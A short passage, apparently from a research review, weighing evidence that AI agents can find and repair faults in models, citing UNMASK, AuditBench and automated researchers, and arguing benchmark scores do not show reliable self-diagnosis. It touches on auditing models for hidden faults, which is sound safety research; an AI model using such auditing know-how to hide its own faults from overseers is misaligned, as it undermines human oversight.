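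The evidence for repair without a human debugger is much stronger than the evidence for imitation, but it concerns faults that people had already identified and built benchmarks for. *UNMASK* automates more of the cycle, from proposing a shortcut to repairing it, though only in classifiers and only for patterns that a line of code can detect. In AuditBench, the agent has to find an unknown fault but doesn't repair it, while the automated researchers repair faults they have been told about. High scores on both tasks would not establish that an agent can diagnose a fault accurately enough for its own repair to work.
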